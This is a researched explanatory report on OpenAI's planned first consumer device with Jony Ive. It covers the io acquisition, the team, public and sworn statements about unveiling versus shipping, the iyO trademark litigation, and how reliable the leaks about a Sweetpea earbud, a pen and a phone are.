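# OpenAI's first consumer device and its planned debut in late 2026

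## What is OpenAI's device project, and who is building it?

OpenAI, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, is developing its first consumer device. ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions, writes text and can carry out some tasks for users, who reach it through phones and laptops made by other companies. OpenAI has had a hardware group since 2025, and that group is working on the device. Jony Ive, who led design at Apple in the years of the iPhone, is directing the design. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had not publicly named the device. Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, according to the biographical note on Emerson Collective's *Sam Altman & Jony Ive* page.

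ChatGPT already runs on any computer or phone a person owns, so it is not obvious what a separate device would look like or do, as Edwards (2026) observed in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*. Altman and Ive have discussed the project publicly several times without making this clear.

In July 2026 OpenAI released the Codex Micro, a $230 keypad developed with the keyboard maker Work Louder for programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Gil (2026), in *OpenAI Just Launched Its First Hardware Product*, rightly called it the company's first piece of hardware, but "not the one you're thinking of". The keypad is an accessory for people who already work at a computer, and its release has no bearing on whether Ive's device is on time.

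### Ive, LoveFrom and the start of io

Ive, who was born in London, moved to California in 1992 to join Apple and rose to chief design officer. After leaving Apple, he started LoveFrom, a small independent design studio, in 2019. Forlini and Herrera (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware*, put its San Francisco staff at 50 to 60 people, including designers, color specialists and sculptors who build objects from scratch. The studio works slowly. Before designing anything for Ferrari's first fully electric car, its best-known outside project, LoveFrom spent months on research and produced four thick books on subjects such as "speed". The car got mixed reviews when Ferrari showed it in May 2026.

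Ive has said that his son Charlie, the first in the family to use ChatGPT, encouraged him to meet Altman. Ive, LoveFrom and OpenAI began working together quietly in 2023, according to *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025). Evans Hankey, who succeeded Ive as Apple's head of industrial design, said in a May 2025 interview that ChatGPT's debut made several of the group realize that hardware would have to change.

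In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Tang Tan, an Apple executive who worked on the iPhone, was leaving the company, and that Ive and Altman's venture was discussing concepts that included home devices. Altman had by then approached Masayoshi Son, the chairman of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, about investing billions of dollars in the venture. Some of OpenAI's directors disliked Altman's fundraising for outside ventures, including this one. The report of home devices came about two years before rumors of earbuds and pens filled the coverage in early 2026.

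In 2024 Ive founded io (legally IO Products, Inc.) with Tan, Hankey and Scott Cannon to develop the device. Its backers included Laurene Powell Jobs, founder of the investment and philanthropy organization Emerson Collective and widow of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs. Her ties to Ive go back to the 1990s, and AppleInsider quotes him as saying that without her "there wouldn't be LoveFrom". She later conducted the interview in which Altman and Ive said the most about the device, so it was a friendly one.

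### What OpenAI bought, and what it did not

On May 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy io, which The Japan Times called the largest purchase in OpenAI's history. OpenAI already held 23 percent of io, a stake it had acquired in the last quarter of 2024, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Teams With iPhone Designer Jony Ive in $6.5 Billion Deal*. It agreed to pay $5 billion in its own shares for the other 77 percent, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI acquires Jony Ive's io Products in $6.5B all-stock deal* (2025). That implies a value of just under $6.5 billion for the whole company, which matches the usual headline price. A CNBC report on the site of NBC DFW puts the total, including the existing stake, at about $6.4 billion.

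Altman and Ive gave no price in their letter. The closest thing to confirmation from inside the deal comes from Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, the law firm that advised Ive and LoveFrom. It said the purchase was for about $6.5 billion in stock and closed on July 9, 2025, the day OpenAI announced that the io team had officially merged with the company.

The deal brought OpenAI few people and no product on the market. Fortune (2025) counted about 55 engineers and designers, who joined a company of roughly 5,000. Engadget's *OpenAI and Jony Ive's startup seal the deal* breaks the number down into the three co-founders other than Ive and around 50 others. OpenAI therefore paid about $91 million in shares for each person who joined. The price was at least partly a bet on the team and on Ive's continued involvement.

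Yet Ive did not come with the company. He and LoveFrom stayed independent, and the letter's wording is that they "assumed deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI". Those responsibilities include its software as well as its devices. So there are three parties to keep apart:

- io was the hardware startup. OpenAI owns it, and its staff are now OpenAI employees.
- LoveFrom is Ive's studio. OpenAI does not own it, and it supplies design.
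- Ive leads the device project but is not an OpenAI employee.

The former io staff became OpenAI's hardware group, and the name io has since become the subject of a trademark dispute. The group still works from the original io building in San Francisco's Jackson Square, while OpenAI's leadership is across town in Mission Bay. Forlini and Herrera saw a risk that this arrangement would cause culture clashes and inefficiency, since several organizations shape each product. They also found that Altman and Ive often visit each other's offices and, by some accounts, are real friends. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well the split works until there is a product.

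### The people running it

Tang Tan is the central figure in the daily work. He is OpenAI's chief hardware officer and reports to Altman, according to Notebookcheck. He spent 25 years at Apple working on the design and manufacture of its main products, according to PC-Tablet's *OpenAI's Hardware Boost*. His manufacturing experience is probably scarcer at OpenAI than his design experience, because the company had never made a physical product and has had to build a manufacturing system from nothing. Hankey brings the industrial design experience. Cyrus Daniel Irani, also recruited from Apple, had long worked on the look and feel of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which is clearly relevant to a device people are meant to talk to.

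Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, represents the company's management in the project. He told a court in February 2026 that OpenAI would not ship any device before the end of February 2027.

The group has grown quickly, and many of its hires have come from Apple. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI is reportedly poaching Apple talent*, citing The Information, reported at least 25 hires from Apple in 2025. PC-Tablet, a much smaller outlet, later reported more than 40. By July 2026 the hardware team had more than 400 employees, according to Forlini and Herrera, about seven times the number who had arrived from io a year earlier.

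Apple claims in its 2026 trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI that more than 400 former Apple employees now work there. This number is easy to confuse with the earlier figure of 400, but it is Apple's own count and covers all of OpenAI, including people who may have nothing to do with hardware. It does not show that the device team consists entirely of former Apple staff.

Many of Ive's former colleagues had left Apple's design studio before io started hiring. About 14 members of his former team left between 2019 and the end of 2023, by Fortune's count at the time, and only about half a dozen of the designers who once reported to him remained. Hankey had also left, and Apple had no obvious replacement for her.

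The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI had signed an agreement with Luxshare, a Chinese contract manufacturer, to assemble the device.

### What Altman and Ive say they want

Altman and Ive have described how the device should feel in some detail, and what it does hardly at all.

When they announced the purchase in May 2025, Altman spoke of working out "how to create a family of devices" for using AI (Michigan Public, 2025). He argued that laptops and phones are outdated and poorly suited to the technology. That month, the two also hinted that the first product would be unobtrusive, portable, and fully aware of its surroundings and of what its user was doing. Quartz reported that Altman was aiming for 100 million units, with shipping by the end of 2026. On October 6, 2025, Altman and Ive spoke together at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. Business Today's *A Conversation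 with Sam and Jony at OpenAI DevDay 2025* describes this as a conversation, not a launch or a demo.

Ive and Altman gave their fullest account of the project in November 2025, when Powell Jobs interviewed them on stage at an Emerson Collective event in San Francisco. Ive said he loved solutions that "teeter on appearing almost naive in their simplicity". He wanted sophisticated products that don't intimidate people and that they use "almost without thought", Axios reported in *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025). Altman praised him for gradually removing everything the device did not need.

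Altman also said that the team had abandoned an earlier prototype they were "quite excited about". Ive had once told him that they would know the design was right when people wanted to lick it or take a bite out of it, and Altman felt no such urge with that version. Then, he said, "we got there all of a sudden". He now had the first prototypes he was happy with and called the work "jaw-droppingly good", as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive and Sam Altman have first prototype of mysterious AI hardware*. Altman did not say what the discarded version was, when the team dropped it, or why its function, as opposed to its look and feel, had fallen short. His account is a reason to be careful with early leaks, which may describe designs the team later abandoned. By July 2026, a person familiar with the plans was telling Forlini and Herrera that the design of the first device was final.

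The device is often described as "peaceful". Altman compared using current devices to walking through Times Square with lights flashing in his face, and said using the new one would feel like sitting in a beautiful cabin by a lake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*). Ive has his own reasons for wanting a calmer device. His longtime friend Clive Grinyer told Forlini and Herrera that Ive feels "some responsibility for what happened with the iPhone", meaning screen addiction and the harms of social media.

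Altman says the device would produce calm by knowing enough about its user to filter things out and judge when something is worth an interruption. It would decide from context, whereas a phone sends a notification because an app's developer wanted it sent. For that it needs, in his words, "incredible contextual awareness of your whole life". He told the same audience that the team had started from the question of what it means for a device to know everything a person has ever thought about, read or said. In Altman's account, then, the calm depends on the surveillance. A device that knew little about its owner would have to either stay silent or interrupt as clumsily as a phone does.

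None of this is evidence of how well the device works. Everyone who has described the prototypes on the record has a stake in them, and OpenAI chose the people who, according to Altman, were surprised by the device's simplicity.

### Unveiling is not shipping

A company can unveil a product, or show it in public, months before shipping it to paying customers. Steve Jobs unveiled the first iPhone in January 2007, and Apple began selling it at the end of June. A company can unveil a device with a stage and a few working units, but to ship it, the company needs mass production, regulators' approval for the device's radios, and a way to handle repairs and returns.

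From the start, reporters have blurred the difference between unveiling the device and releasing it, which has caused much of the confusion about OpenAI's schedule. In the November 2025 interview, Powell Jobs asked Ive when people would see the devices, and he said he thought it would be "even less than" two years. Only Axios matched her question, writing that the device would be "unveiled" within two years. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that it would be "released" in that time. 9to5Mac wrote that the pair expected to "start building the product" in less than two years, and later in the same article that it would be "ready" by then.

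In January 2026, Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of the year. He did not commit to selling it in 2026. Later that week, Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming* reported the same remark as meaning that the device was "scheduled to be released" in that period.

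OpenAI's promotional video from May 2025 closed with the text "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year", which commits the company to showing its work but not to selling anything. Quartz reported much more ambitious goals of 100 million units and an end-of-2026 shipping date. Welinder's court statement rules out that date, but not an unveiling in 2026. In July 2026, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot* (Horne, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI planned to show the device before the end of the year and start selling it in 2027.

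## What did OpenAI promise for 2026, and what had appeared by December?

OpenAI promised very little for 2026. Lehane forecast an unveiling in the second half of the year, and Welinder then ruled out sales before the end of February 2027. By early December, with less than four weeks left in the year, OpenAI had apparently not shown the device. Many news stories from early 2026 describe a 2026 launch that slipped to 2027, mostly because reporters treated the unveiling Lehane forecast as a launch.

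### Lehane's remarks in Davos

On January 19, 2026, Lehane spoke at Axios's venue in Davos during the World Economic Forum. He listed "devices" among OpenAI's big attractions for the year and told the journalist Ina Fried that he would have news to share "much later in the year", Axios reported. He said OpenAI was "looking at something in the latter part" of 2026, which he called the "most likely" timeline, but added, "we will see how things advance". He would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

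The word "unveil" is Axios' own. Axios quoted only "on track" from the remark behind its headline, and its other quotations from Lehane don't specify what would happen late in the year. His phrase "looking at something" could mean a stage presentation, a short film or the start of orders. But Axios also reported that Lehane did not commit to putting the device on sale in 2026, so an unveiling is the fair reading. T3's *Sir Jony Ive's OpenAI device gets a tentative release date* later printed Axios' whole sentence as a quotation from Lehane, which makes him sound more definite than he was.

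Nor did Lehane describe the device. Axios credited the word "peaceful", and the claim that its simplicity will shock people, to Altman.

Lehane handles global affairs and does not run the hardware group. He was in a good position to know when OpenAI planned to make an announcement, but probably couldn't judge as well whether the engineers would be ready.

Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chip company Qualcomm, also spoke at Axios House and gave a small hint that OpenAI was already dealing with suppliers. He would not say whether the device would contain a Qualcomm chip, but he did say, "We've been working with them." He gave no date and left it to OpenAI to talk about its device.

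### How an unveiling became a release

Within days, the promise had grown from showing a product to releasing one. Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* said the device was "scheduled to be released", and also recalled that OpenAI's first products "were set to be shown in 2026, too". By using "too", the article treats showing a product and releasing it as the same event.

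Quartz went from describing a reveal to describing a release within a single article. It first said OpenAI was "planning to reveal" the device, then two paragraphs later said Lehane had called 2026 the "most likely" release date. Axios had used "most likely" to describe the timeline for an unveiling.

These shortcuts did little harm until Welinder gave his date in February. Reporters then compared it with a 2026 release that OpenAI had never announced, and concluded that the device was late. 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive's AI hardware is delayed to 2027* said the device "had originally been scheduled to launch later this year". According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027*, the company's "original stated goal" was to ship before the end of 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* (2026) mentioned that the earlier plan was for an unveiling,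 but still called the February 2027 date "later than the timeline the company previously cited publicly". T3, following Business Insider, correctly reported that Lehane's timeline "referred only to the product reveal date".

MacRumors' version has some basis. Altman was reportedly aiming to ship by the end of 2026. The Financial Times also reported in the fall of 2025 that the project had unsolved problems with computing capacity, the assistant's "personality" and the privacy of an always-on device. According to *OpenAI–Jony Ive AI Device Faces Reported Delays*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news and so a weak source, these problems could push the launch past 2026. The device may well have fallen behind a private schedule, but OpenAI had not publicly set a date for selling it.

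Other outlets made a different mistake and treated Welinder's earliest possible date as the planned one. Complex's *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Designed by Johnny Ive* called the date a "new shipping target", T3's headline used the phrase "tentative release date", and heise online's headline, *OpenAI's AI gadget will arrive in 2027*, turned it into a prediction. Welinder only ruled out shipping before the end of February 2027, so his statement would still be true if the device shipped in 2028 or never shipped at all.

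### The official statements on timing

The table leaves out anonymous press reports and lists what OpenAI, io and the people leading the project said about timing themselves.

| Date | Who and where | What they said | Showing or selling? | How binding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | OpenAI, video announcing the io purchase | "We look forward to sharing our work with you next year" | Showing | Not binding; publicity |
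| June 2025 | io, court filing | io is "at least a year away from offering any goods or services" | Selling | A formal statement to a court, but only an earliest date |
| June 2025 | Tang Tan, declaration to the same court | The prototype is "at least a year away from being offered for sale" | Selling | Formal evidence, but only an earliest date |
| October 2025 | Altman and Ive, on stage at DevDay | Hardware will take time; expect nothing very soon | Unclear | Not binding; conversation |
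| November 2025 | Ive, on stage with Laurene Powell Jobs | "Even less than" two years | Showing, going by the question | Not binding; conversation |
| January 19, 2026 | Lehane, Davos | "On track" for the second half of 2026; "most likely" | Showing | Not binding; hedged when he said it |
| February 9, 2026 | Welinder, sworn statement | No shipment "before the end of February 2027" | Selling | Sworn, but only an earliest date |
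| July 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, interview | "Coming soon" | Unclear | Not binding; no date |

None of these statements includes a date by which customers would have the device. The statements about selling it all include an earliest date, and those about showing it are informal.

Both statements from June 2025 appear in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI vs. iyO*, an article on the papers that OpenAI and io filed in a trademark lawsuit. "At least a year" from then meant no sales before about June 2026. Welinder's earliest date, about eight months later, is consistent with that. Tan also told the court that the prototype's design was "not yet finalized". Altman later said that the team had dropped an earlier prototype, so Tan may have been describing a different device from the one OpenAI now plans to sell.

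In July 2026 Brockman told the journalist Joanna Stern that OpenAI was building a "family of devices" (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*), a phrase Altman had used when he announced the io purchase. Brockman would not say what form the devices might take, and he gave no release date to update Lehane's timetable. If Welinder's statement still held, anyone hoping to buy one would have to wait at least seven months.

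### What Welinder's statement is worth

Welinder's statement about the schedule is the firmest, because he made it under oath in the lawsuit over the name "io". The audio startup iyO wanted the court to block OpenAI's use of that name, and a hearing was due in April 2026. On February 9 OpenAI asked the court to postpone it until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers argued that an April hearing would be "both unnecessary and impractical". The distant shipping date in Welinder's statement helped that argument, since a product that nobody can buy for another year is less likely to confuse shoppers now.

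The date Welinder gave was probably honest at the time. OpenAI had a reason to make the device sound far off, but giving a false date would have been risky, because he was under oath and an early launch would have exposed the exaggeration. The date also fits Lehane's refusal, three weeks earlier, to commit to a sale in 2026. OpenAI may already have known in Davos that the device would not go on sale that year.

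Welinder added that OpenAI had not yet created packaging or marketing materials for the device. This is normal for a product at least a year from sale, and OpenAI still had several months to prepare for an unveiling in the second half of 2026. The coverage of the filing includes no comment from him on whether the unveiling was still planned, and Complex noted at the time that this was unclear.

A sworn statement about a company's plans also doesn't oblige the company to keep to them. In the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), dated April 23, Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered another part of Welinder's declaration, in which he said that OpenAI had decided not to use the name "io" for AI hardware. Thompson did not think his word was enough to rule out a change of mind, and granted iyO the injunction.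 The order does not cover the shipping date, so OpenAI could ship the device earlier without violating it, although the company would have to explain the change.

According to Thompson's order, OpenAI's lawyers argued in March 2026 that no products were on sale and that the company had not announced what the device would do. They also said OpenAI had adopted a different name, which does not appear in the order. TechRepublic had reported in February that the company would share its new name later. The lawyers said OpenAI would sell its devices on its own website, so an order page would most likely appear there first.

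### The fake Super Bowl advertisement

Over the Super Bowl weekend before Welinder's filing, many people thought they had seen the device. A Reddit post claimed that OpenAI had made a commercial unveiling it and then pulled the ad. The accompanying video showed the actor Alexander Skarsgård in silver headphones, tapping a reflective puck. It spread widely on social media, and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian was among those who shared it, according to MacRumors. The Reddit post later disappeared.

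The advertisement's absence from television didn't disprove the story, because the advertisement was said to have been pulled before it aired. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsay McCallum told Wired that the company had nothing to do with it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's first AI device won't arrive until 2027*. OpenAI later called the video "totally fake". The Verge reported that the images were a hoax, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays First Consumer Device to 2027*.

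A company might deny a real leak to protect a surprise, so the denial alone is weak evidence. Welinder's declaration is stronger, because he swore on the Monday after the game that OpenAI had no marketing material for the device, and a finished commercial would certainly count. The headphones are also inconsistent with Tan's 2025 statement that the prototype was not a wearable. The silver headphones and the puck are therefore not evidence of what OpenAI is building.

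### The position in early December 2026

After February, the main evidence that OpenAI still planned to show the device in 2026 came from unnamed people. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, published in the same month as Welinder's filing, that the first product would come out in early 2027. In July, Bloomberg reported that the device would be unveiled in 2026 and go on sale in 2027, with the caveat, relayed by Horne, that the timeline could change. Both reports are consistent with Welinder's date for when sales might start, but that date was already public and may have shaped them. Only Bloomberg's report supports Lehane's target of a 2026 unveiling. Brockman did not repeat that target in the interview Gangwar covered about two weeks later.

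By the fall, OpenAI had still not shown the device. On November 26, Edwards asked Tony Fadell, who worked with Ive at Apple and is best known as the "father of the iPod", what form it might take. Fadell went through the rumors of a phone, a pendant, a pen and a speaker, but he was speculating from outside the project, and Edwards had nothing firmer from OpenAI. Altman and Ive presumably did not show the device at OpenAI's 2026 DevDay in September, since Edwards was still asking two months later what it might look like.

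News and web searches on December 6, 2026 found no unveiling. They did not cover OpenAI's own website, where a small notice might go unreported for a while, but a public showing of Ive's first OpenAI product would almost certainly have made the news. OpenAI had therefore very likely not unveiled the device by that date. The company is also very unlikely to have shipped it, since that would contradict Welinder's sworn statement as well.

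Lehane's forecast could still come true, with 25 days left in the year. If OpenAI doesn't unveil the device by then, it can say that "most likely" was never a promise. A December unveiling is possible, especially as the design was reportedly final by July, but January or later seems more likely. Late December is an awkward time to introduce a consumer product, and OpenAI has little to gain from hurrying because it told the court it would not ship before the end of February.

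If OpenAI showed its device in January 2027 and then took as long to release it as Apple did with the first iPhone, customers would get it that summer.

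## Was the first device going to be an earbud?

OpenAI's first device was probably not going to be an earbud. In January 2026, a week before Lehane spoke in Davos, a leak described an OpenAI earbud codenamed Sweetpea in so much detail that several outlets treated it as the company's first device. Nearly all of the detail came from one anonymous blogger, and io had told a court months earlier that its first product would not go in the ear. Later reports, such as the Bloomberg one that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed in July, describe a screenless speaker. OpenAI may also have been developing an earbud, and there is better evidence for that than for the earbud being its first device.

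### Where the Sweetpea story came from

The story began on January 12, 2026 with a post on X by Smart Pikachu, a consumer electronics blogger who also writes on the Chinese network Weibo. It said that OpenAI's "To-go" project, which the blogger had mentioned before, was "a special audio product to replace Airpod". SoundGuys' *The race for AI earbuds just got real* (2026) set out the claims the next day:

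- Two pill-shaped earpieces would rest behind the ears and live in a metal case shaped like a smooth, egg-like stone.
- The main chip would be a 2-nanometer one of the class found in new smartphones, and a second, custom chip would operate an iPhone by giving commands to Siri.
- The parts would cost nearly as much as a phone's.
- OpenAI would launch the product in September and make 40 to 50 million units in the first year.
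- Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer best known for assembling iPhones, was to prepare for five OpenAI devices by the end of 2028, including a pen and something for the home. Sweetpea had priority.

Gizmodo quoted the blogger as writing that Samsung's Exynos was the "most favored" main chip, so by this account OpenAI had not yet chosen one. Saleem's headline, *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" Earbuds To Use Samsung's 2nm Exynos Chip*, omitted that uncertainty. The Decoder's *OpenAI's "Sweetpea" AI wearable allegedly takes aim at Apple's Airpods* included a drawing of the components, with a sensor that detects electrical signals from muscles. Such a sensor might let a wearer give commands by moving the jaw or face.

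It is hard to say how reliable Smart Pikachu is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Working on Three Hardware Devices* called the author "a trusted tech blogger", but the only Sweetpea claim whose date has passed, the September launch, was wrong. Welinder's sworn statement had ruled out that launch within a month of the post.

The leak looked better supported than it was because many outlets repeated it. Wareable's *Supply chain rumors suggest OpenAI is moving production to Vietnam* and Tom's Guide's *AirPods killer?* both credited Smart Pikachu. Android Central's *OpenAI's first steps into AI hardware leaks* credited the Chinese site Sohu, by way of Gizmochina, but described the same metal egg, two capsules and manufacturer. By the time Axios attributed the earbud to "some publications and alleged leaks" a week later, a reader could have found half a dozen articles that all relied on one source.

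### The pen

More than one source reported on Gumdrop shortly before the Sweetpea post. According to TrendForce's *OpenAI Reportedly Shifts First AI Hardware Order from China's Luxshare to Foxconn*, Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that OpenAI had moved the order for its first device from Luxshare to Foxconn because it did not want the device made in China. Foxconn would make it in Vietnam or the United States, for release in 2026 or 2027. Jing and Hsiao, in *OpenAI's Gumdrop device aims to break free from Apple, Google grip*, reported the same move from their own supply-chain sources, and Smart Pikachu also named Vietnam. These three sources may have talked to some of the same people, but their reports are still better supported than any detail about Sweetpea.

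The claim that Gumdrop is a pen is weaker. It came from South Korea's Chosun Daily, whose industry sources described a pen-style gadget that combines handwriting, voice and ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the device was still being designed and might be a smart pen or a portable audio gadget, with a microphone and a camera.

The reports differ on what "Gumdrop" refers to. Jing and Hsiao used it for OpenAI's first device. According to IBTimes UK, Smart Pikachu used it for the whole hardware effort, which then included three projects that suppliers were evaluating. If Smart Pikachu is right, the claims that Gumdrop is moving to Foxconn and that OpenAI is designing a pen could both be true even if the pen is neither the first product nor called Gumdrop.

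### The phone

Reports of an OpenAI phone started on April 27, 2026 with Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who tracks Apple's suppliers. Kuo argued that an AI agent needs to know a user's location, activity, communications and circumstances in real time, and that only a phone captures all of these. He concluded that OpenAI would have to control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent. The same day, Altman posted that it was time to rethink how people design operating systems and user interfaces, which fits Kuo's report but doesn't confirm it.

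By July the reported plan was more specific. *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's hardware roadmap, described a phone with a custom version of MediaTek's Dimensity 9600 chip and said mass production had moved up to the first half of 2027. The phone would follow the speaker, and glasses, a lamp and "possibly" earphones would come later.

The newest report, *OpenAI将进军手机市场 产品最快2027年有望上市* (王, 2026), was published on November 19 by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. It said that Foxconn's subsidiary FIH had won the order to assemble the phone, which would go on sale in late 2027 or in 2028, and that Luxshare and other Apple suppliers would contribute parts. All of this came from one person in the supply chain, and Foxconn had not replied to a request for comment. A few hours later, *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*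 (Keverenge, 2026) credited another Chinese outlet, Securities Times, and "supply chain sources" in the plural. The two stories match so closely that their information probably came from the same person.

Kuo and the Cailian Press source seem to be separate, so the phone is better supported than the earbud. But Kuo has a mixed record on OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Upcoming AI Device*, he said in 2025 that io's device could be worn around the neck, but Tan told a court that the prototype was not a wearable.

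| Claim | Where it started | Single source or corroborated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweetpea is an audio product worn behind the ear | Smart Pikachu | Single source |
| Sweetpea has a 2-nanometer chip, probably Samsung's | Smart Pikachu | Single source |
| OpenAI will make 40 to 50 million Sweetpea units in the first year | Smart Pikachu | Single source |
| Sweetpea launches in September 2026 | Smart Pikachu | Single source, and wrong |
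| Foxconn will make OpenAI's first device | Economic Daily News | Corroborated, perhaps by overlapping sources |
| Gumdrop is a pen | Chosun Daily | Weakly supported; others left the form open |
| OpenAI is developing a phone | Kuo | Corroborated by Cailian Press |
| The phone has a custom MediaTek chip | Kuo | Single source |
| FIH will assemble the phone | Cailian Press | Single source |

### How a leak can be right about a prototype and wrong about the order

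People who work for suppliers see drawings, sample parts and requests for price quotes, often well before the public hears of a product, but they usually can't see how the customer ranks its projects. A company considering a speaker, an earbud and a pen may ask for quotes on all three in the same month. The earbud would then look like the planned device to people at the factory quoting for it.

Sales targets and dates are also less reliable than shapes and materials. Customers have reason to set early deadlines and to quote high volumes, which lower the price per part. So someone could have given Foxconn the "40 to 50 million" figure without anyone at OpenAI believing it. Sales that high would be extraordinary in the first year for a company that had never sold a consumer device.

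Leaks also lag behind decisions. When OpenAI drops a prototype, as it has at least once, parts makers might not find out for months, or might keep working on a design that has moved from first product to third. Smart Pikachu's claim that Sweetpea had priority is therefore one of the least trustworthy parts of the leak, even if the earpieces were real.

### What OpenAI told the court

io made its statements in June 2025, in the trademark case against iyO, which makes a custom-fitted earpiece. io and OpenAI therefore wanted to show that their product was different. 9to5Mac reproduced the wording of three statements, which cover different things:

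- Tan described "the prototype Sam Altman referenced in the video", meaning the film that announced the io purchase. He said that "it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device".
- io said that "the first product it intends to offer is not an in-ear device".
- Hankey said that io had "no current plans to offer a custom-molded earpiece product".

Tan ruled out every kind of wearable, but only for one prototype with an unfinished design. io's statement covers its first product, whatever it turns out to be, but rules out only in-ear devices. Press reports soon combined the two statements. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Won't Be Wearable, Court Filings Reveal* (2025) reported Tan as saying that the first device io planned to launch was neither in-ear nor wearable. 9to5Mac's *'Not a wearable', court documents detail OpenAI's plans for its AI hardware* originally omitted the word "first"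 in two places and added it that night.

In its April 2026 order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted OpenAI's lawyers as arguing that the company's "first hardware product will not be an in-ear device". 9to5Mac's *Court sides with iyO in trademark fight against OpenAI and Jony Ive* described OpenAI's position more broadly, saying that the product would not be "an AI-powered wearable".

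Sweetpea supposedly sits behind the ear, so "not an in-ear device" doesn't literally exclude it. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI was relying on this distinction. Its lawyers were arguing that the product was too unlike iyO's for buyers to confuse the two, and they would have looked dishonest if OpenAI had then launched a talking computer worn on the ear.

None of the statements rules out an earbud as a second or third product, and io had clearly studied the idea. It bought earbuds, hearing aids and at least 30 sets of headphones. *Court filings reveal OpenAI and io's early work on an AI device* (Zeff, 2025) reports that the companies had considered devices that were "desktop-based and mobile, wireless and wired, wearable and portable". Marwan Rammah, an io engineer, suggested to Tan that they buy a large database of 3D ear scans as a "helpful starting point on ergonomics". It is unclear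 whether they did.

9to5Mac concluded that io "obviously plans on releasing an in-ear device". That goes too far, since anyone designing a product that talks would want to hear how competing products sound. The ear scans are better evidence, because they would be of no use to someone designing a speaker.

Altman had also told iyO's chief executive in March 2025 that he was working on "something competitive". In *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit cited correspondence from io that used the same word. The word doesn't point to an earbud either. The judges considered the products related because both companies presented theirs as replacements for traditional computers, and a speaker could be one too.

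### What an earbud would have to do

*A Survey of Earable Technology* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "earables" to mean computers worn in or around the ear that can play sound, interact with the wearer and sense the body. The problem with putting a phone's chip in an earable is power. The figures below are rough, but the gaps between them are large enough that precision doesn't matter much.

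An ordinary wireless earbud's battery stores about 0.2 watt-hours, against 15 to 20 for a phone's. To last five hours, the earbud can draw only 0.04 watts on average. A phone chip under heavy load draws several watts, and at 2 watts it would drain the earbud in six minutes. Moving the hardware behind the ear, as hearing aids do, makes room for a bigger battery, but tripling the capacity would still give only 18 minutes.

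Because of heat, the earpiece's chip could run at full power only in short bursts. A small object with 10 square centimeters of exposed surface sheds roughly 0.01 watts in still air for each degree Celsius above its surroundings. A steady 0.1 watts would therefore make the earpiece, which sits against skin, about 10 degrees warmer than the air.

An earbud's microphones are well placed to pick up speech. They are about 15 centimeters from the wearer's mouth, while a smart speaker across the room might be 2.4 meters away. Ignoring echoes, the voice is about 24 decibels louder at the earbud, which makes speech much easier to pick out from noise. Microphones placed behind the ear lose some of this advantage because the ear is between them and the mouth.

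Earbuds usually handle sound themselves and send heavier computing to a phone or, through the phone, to remote servers. Axios' summary of the rumors had Sweetpea relying on the cloud. If so, it is not obvious why it would need a phone-class chip. The chip would make more sense in the earbuds' case, which has room for a larger battery, but then the wearer would have to keep the case nearby. Relying on an iPhone is also a problem, because Apple decides what accessories are allowed to do. The custom chip for commanding Siri sounds like a fragile way around Apple's control.

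iyO had tried to do without the phone. Chen, in *These Are the First AI Earbuds You Can Use Without a Phone*, described the iyO One, and the prototype that Axios' *AI computer on your ears* (2024) covered consisted of two large earbuds, custom-fitted to the wearer. They cost $999, according to OpenAI's filings. When Tan and Welinder tried iyO's earpiece in May 2025, it failed repeatedly, Zeff reported. Demos fail for all sorts of reasons, but the size and price suggest how much an earbud has to give up to work alone.

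### How likely was Sweetpea?

Sweetpea was probably a real project, perhaps 70 percent likely. The leak is specific, io had looked into hearing aids and ear scans, and OpenAI has said it wants a family of devices. The main reason for doubt is that the court filings had been public since June 2025, so someone could have used them to make up a plausible OpenAI earbud. Smart Pikachu may also have attributed real parts to the wrong customer or product.

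The chance that Sweetpea was both real and the planned first product is much lower, about 5 percent. Smart Pikachu could have been right about its priority in January 2026 only if OpenAI switched to an earbud after June 2025 and away from it again by March 2026, when its lawyers ruled out an in-ear device, or if OpenAI was using the difference between "in" and "behind" the ear to conceal its plan. An earbud later in the family is much more plausible, though even the July roadmap lists earphones only as a possibility.

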